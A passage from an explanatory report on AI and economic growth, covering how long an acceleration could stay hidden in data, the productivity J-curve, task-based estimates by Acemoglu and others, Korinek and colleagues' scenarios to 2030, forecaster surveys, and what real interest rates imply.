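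The result for downloads is more discouraging. If developers release more software but people don't download more of it, the additional releases may be worth little. People have limited time to use new programs, so their attention could be the next weak link. But download counts exclude software that companies write for their own use, and one good program can be worth more than many poor ones. GDP would also miss some of the benefit, since a free program adds nothing to it directly.

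### How long could an acceleration stay hidden?

Ordinary fluctuations in growth can hide an acceleration for decades. Suppose growth averages 2% a year, and chance typically moves it 2 percentage points above or below that average, independently each year. An observer wants to keep the risks of missing a change and of raising a false alarm to at most 5% each. If growth suddenly rose to 10%, one year of data would be enough. If it rose to 4%, the observer would need about 11 years, and if it rose to 3%, about 43.

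Gradual hyperbolic growth is also hard to recognise. In the equation from the start of the report, if growth is 2% today and b is 0.5, output becomes infinite in 100 years. After ten years, growth has risen only to 2.2%, and output is about 1% larger than it would have been with steady growth. Under the same assumptions about luck, the observer would need about 49 years of data to tell the two paths apart, when growth would be 3.9%. So current GDP figures can rule out a large jump in growth, but not the early stages of a slow acceleration.

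Progress in AI itself might be easier to judge because it is faster. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how soon someone could tell steady progress from self-sustaining acceleration in AI research. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each one multiplies AI's capability. The average wait for the next improvement stays the same if progress is steady, but each improvement shortens it if progress is accelerating.

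The observer in this model has several advantages. They see every improvement as it happens, know how often improvements normally arrive, and know exactly how much each would speed up the next. Even so, for a 5% chance of either error, they have to see roughly

3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements before deciding, where ℓ is the proportional increase in the rate of arrival after each one (strictly, the increase in its logarithm). The formula is most accurate when ℓ is small. If each improvement has an eighth of the effect on the rate, the observer needs four times as many.

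Li and colleagues illustrate this with returns to research of about 1.4 and capability that initially doubles every 4.5 months. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, the observer needs about 30 of them by the formula, and around a third of the expected time to the singularity then remains. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about eight or nine. After nine, 9% of the expected time remains, less than two of the original 19 months. An acceleration that happens in a few large steps could therefore be almost over before anyone could be confident that it was happening.

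Li and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts. Real observers would do worse in some ways, since they wouldn't know the normal rate of progress in advance. The paper suggests, without proving it, that they would therefore need about 1.6 times as many improvements. Real improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. But observers can use evidence that the paper's model leaves out, such as companies' own measures of how much research AI does.

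### Why productivity might rise late

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. To benefit from computers or AI, companies have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and collect data. National accounts mostly record the cost of this work and not the valuable asset it produces.

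Official figures don't count the work of redesigning a business around AI as output, so they understate progress while companies are investing in that work and overstate it when the benefits arrive. For example, a company's 100 employees might produce 100 units of output a year. If ten of them spend a year on a redesign, recorded output falls to 90. If all 100 then produce 120 units the next year, measured productivity first falls by 10% and then rises by a third. Counting the redesign as 10 units of output would show no fall in the first year and a 20% gain in the second.

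When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this to computer hardware and software, they estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than in the official figures. The adjustment is large, but it relies on inferring the value of assets that nobody records. It also affects the level of productivity more than its growth, since 16% spread over several decades adds less than half a percentage point a year.

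The J-curve is a reason to expect a delay, but it can't be used to predict how large the later gains will be. Even if AI turned out to be of little use, companies would still spend time reorganising around it, and measured productivity would still suffer at first. The current figures show no obvious dip, since productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the previous decade. Either companies have spent relatively little on reorganising so far, or other gains have outweighed the lost productivity. The figures will be more informative once investment in data centres levels off. If productivity growth then rises, companies are probably benefiting from what they built, whereas a return to 1.5% would suggest that much of the recent pickup came from the investment boom.

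## How much faster growth do economists, AI companies and markets expect?

Growth data so far are consistent with almost any view of AI, so forecasts depend mostly on their assumptions. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) found predictions that AI would add between 0.1 and about 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. Scenarios that assume much more capable AI show growth as high as 15% a year.

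### One formula, very different answers

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, multiplies two numbers:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If a task takes up 10% of all spending and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result that works best for small changes. Acemoglu builds up the two numbers as follows:

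- AI could do more than half of the activities in tasks that make up 20% of the economy, judging by ratings that researchers got from GPT-4.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. AI therefore affects 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27%. This is the average of two studies, in which ChatGPT made people 40% faster at short writing tasks and an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% faster.
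- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If firms also invest more because of AI, GDP rises by about 0.9% to 1.6% over the decade.

The 23% is the weakest of these inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, and Acemoglu applies it to every kind of AI task because he had no other estimate. He also thinks 0.66% may be too high, since early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. If 27% of the affected tasks are hard to learn and bring only a quarter of the benefit, the gain falls to 0.53%. Including an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster raises the gain to about 0.9%. The calculation leaves out any effect of AI on scientific research, which Acemoglu doesn't expect to matter much within ten years.

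Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with their own reading of the evidence on each input. They arrive at a central estimate of about 0.7 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. The inputs are the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those that firms can profitably hand over, and the saving on each. Because they multiply, each has to be only a little over twice as large to raise the result tenfold. For example, exposure of 44%, a profitable share of 50% and a labour saving of 59% would give 0.69 points a year. (These values are only an illustration, not the ones Aghion and Bunel chose.)

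Aghion and Bunel's second estimate assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as past technological revolutions did, which would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. But if AI mainly keeps growth from slowing, as electricity and computers did, it could add a full point without raising total growth much above 2%.

More recent estimates also fall well short of explosive growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, add up projected gains in 65 American industries and find that AI would add at most 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Almost all of that gain is a rise in the level of GDP, and the annual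 growth rate rises permanently by only 0.04 percentage points.

### What has happened to the inputs since 2024?

AI has already spread across more kinds of work than Acemoglu expected, but people still use it for only a small part of that work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, based on how people used Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. It assumes people use AI about one time in ten when they do those tasks, which means AI contributes to 1.4% of all work. Acemoglu's figure for ten years ahead was 4.6%.

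The cost savings have changed less. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues use productivity gains of 35% to 57% on work done with AI, which make that work 26% to 36% cheaper. With labour earning 60% of income, these figures imply that AI has raised TFP by about 0.3% so far. After about two years, that is nearly half of Acemoglu's total for the decade, although it would not show up in GDP statistics. The "one time in ten" is also a rough judgement. It draws on a government survey in which 18% of firms said they used AI, and most of those firms use it for only a few tasks.

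Estimates based on conversations with Claude are much larger. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic used this data to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year within the same framework. One study of conversations implied that people were about five times as productive on the tasks they gave Claude. Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that gain, measured in logarithms, because field trials have found much smaller gains. Conversations probably overstate the benefit, since people tend to bring Claude the work it does well, and transcripts don't include the time people spend checking the answers afterward.

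### What would it take to reach 15% growth?

Acemoglu's forecast is based on AI roughly as it was in 2024. Other economists assume that AI will keep improving until it can do nearly everything, and work out what would follow. Acemoglu cites a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which GDP doubles over ten years in the baseline case (average growth of 7% a year) and quadruples in an aggressive one (15% a year). In their model, harder tasks need more computing, so machines take them over as computing becomes more plentiful. Machines eventually do every task if there is a limit to how hard tasks can get; otherwise, some work may remain for people.

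GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, also includes the decision to invest. Spending on chips and research lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more spending. The model assumes that investors foresee this and choose the best amount to spend, so it is better for estimating how much investment could pay off than for predicting what companies will do.

In a 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues describe three possible paths for the American economy. Each starts from the mid-2026 estimates above, and the table shows where each path leads by the start of 2030.

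| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
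| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI contributes to about 1.4% of work now. Within three and a half years, that share would have to rise about threefold in the modest case, ninefold in the substantial case and 21-fold in the extreme case. The extreme case also requires a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. Productivity is 13% higher, and the extra capital accounts for most of the remaining increase in GDP. Nobody has measured how readily investors would supply that capital. If the supply responded only a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, GDP would be 21% higher instead of 32%.

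The 15% growth rate comes from companies adopting AI for a large amount of work in a short time, not from the feedback loops that drive explosive growth in other models. Even in the extreme case, the growth of new ideas rises only from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. Economic growth would therefore fall back after the surge unless AI kept improving or spread to physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 partly because they leave out robots, and they also omit some ways research could speed up automation. They acknowledge that their model can't produce a singularity and probably understates AI's effect on innovation.

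In the extreme case, the economy would double every four and a half years, as press reports say, though the paper's own text rounds this to five. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) gives the four-and-a-half-year figure alongside growth of 15%, but an economy growing 15% a year takes almost exactly five years to double. The figures don't match because the paper measures growth as a change in logarithms. Its 15.4% means that the economy is nearly 17% larger after a year, and at that rate it doubles in four and a half years.

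Anthropic has a commercial interest in these scenarios, because it sells the technology and raises money from investors who expect it to be valuable. The company says it does this research so that society and workers benefit from AI, and the scenarios include harm to workers. In the extreme case, pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% below what it would be without AI, and almost one in five of those workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues also publish their equations, assign no probabilities to the scenarios and say that current evidence can't rule out any of them.

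Public accounts have been less careful. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. That figure comes from the model's most extreme scenario. The article also says AI would do almost all knowledge work in this scenario, but in the model it does just under half.

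### Economists who expect powerful AI but ordinary growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents first forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account. They then made new forecasts for three levels of AI progress by 2030:

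- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can fit years of research into months or even days.

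AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%. Yet the median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5% in every group, slightly above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the rapid scenario, experts expected growth to reach about 4% by 2050, while economists alone expected 3.5%.

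These forecasts are much lower than Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which growth is about four times as fast even without robots. Some of the difference comes from assumptions about adoption. Karger and colleagues specified what AI could do and reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical problems might delay its use. Korinek and colleagues assume that people use AI for 60% of the work it can affect. If that share stayed at 10%, the productivity gain in the extreme scenario would be a sixth as large.

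Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for a forecast that runs to 2050, because companies would have had twenty years to start using the technology. Economists who expect 3.5% growth even then must also think that the remaining human tasks, or other obstacles, would hold output back. Jones and Tonetti's simulations show how weak links could do this, but mostly for AI that automates tasks at past rates, and the AI in the rapid scenario is much stronger than that.

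Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mostly because they differ on how much rapid AI progress would raise it, rather than on how likely rapid progress is. For example, suppose two people both expect 2% growth without rapid progress. If both expect 4% with it, but one puts the chance of rapid progress at 10% and the other at 30%, their overall forecasts differ by 0.4 percentage points. If both put the chance at 20%, but one expects rapid progress to bring 3% growth and the other 10%, their forecasts differ by 1.4 points. The finding contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's view that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Faster AI progress might therefore do little to settle the disagreement until its effects show up in the economy.

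Respondents were also less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than about growth overall. A median of 3.5% is compatible with many economists seeing some chance of 10% or 30% growth, so it doesn't contradict Davidson's 2021 estimate of at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. The median does show that most economists don't expect such growth even from very capable AI.

The public's answers also depend heavily on the question. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save and what would happen to displaced workers, rather than how fast the economy would grow. They ran the answers through their model, which produced median growth of 5.3%, about twice the public's direct forecast in the other survey. For half of the respondents, the result was between 3%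 and 10%. People may not realise how much growth their views of AI imply, or the model may overestimate it. Respondents also disagreed widely about how much time AI would save on tasks suited to it. About 30% expected it to save none, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### What do interest rates imply?

Survey respondents lose little by being wrong, but investors can lose a lot of money. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore looked for signs of fast growth in real interest rates, meaning interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. (Halperin is also a co-author of the survey by Karger and colleagues and of the model of automated research by Davidson and colleagues.)

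People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. Economists often write this as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

Here θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that investors who feared human extinction from AI would also save less, because nobody would be left to spend the savings. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither very fast growth nor extinction soon. The three economists also found that long-term real rates have tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth.

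In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% a year above inflation. In late 2021, they had paid less than inflation. Most of the rise came in 2022, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to have caused it.

A yield of 2.5% is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that explosive growth is coming, but it is much weaker evidence on whether investors see a small chance of it. If output grew by 30% a year for a decade or more, investors would be so rich that the money from an old bond would hardly matter to them. A 10% chance of this would make a 30-year bond worth about 10% less to them today, and so raise its yield by only 0.35 percentage points. An even chance would raise the yield by 2.3 points. Government borrowing, an ageing population or a change in monetary policy could easily hide the smaller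 effect.

The test also assumes that the people who save will share in the growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total income from work is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all the gains. Workers who expected that might save more in case they lost their jobs, which would push interest rates down. Investors could also be wrong about AI. Those who expect a boom may prefer shares in chip companies, since a bet against long-term bonds can lose money for years before it pays off.

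By the same reasoning, if people expected growth to rise from 2% to 15%, as in the extreme scenario, the formula with θ at 1 implies that real interest rates would rise by about 13 points. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, because the model doesn't yet link it to growth. They plan to add the link and acknowledge that it could raise the return substantially. Firms would then have to pay much more for the capital that the scenario requires, so growth would probably be slower than 15% unless foreign savers supplied that capital cheaply.
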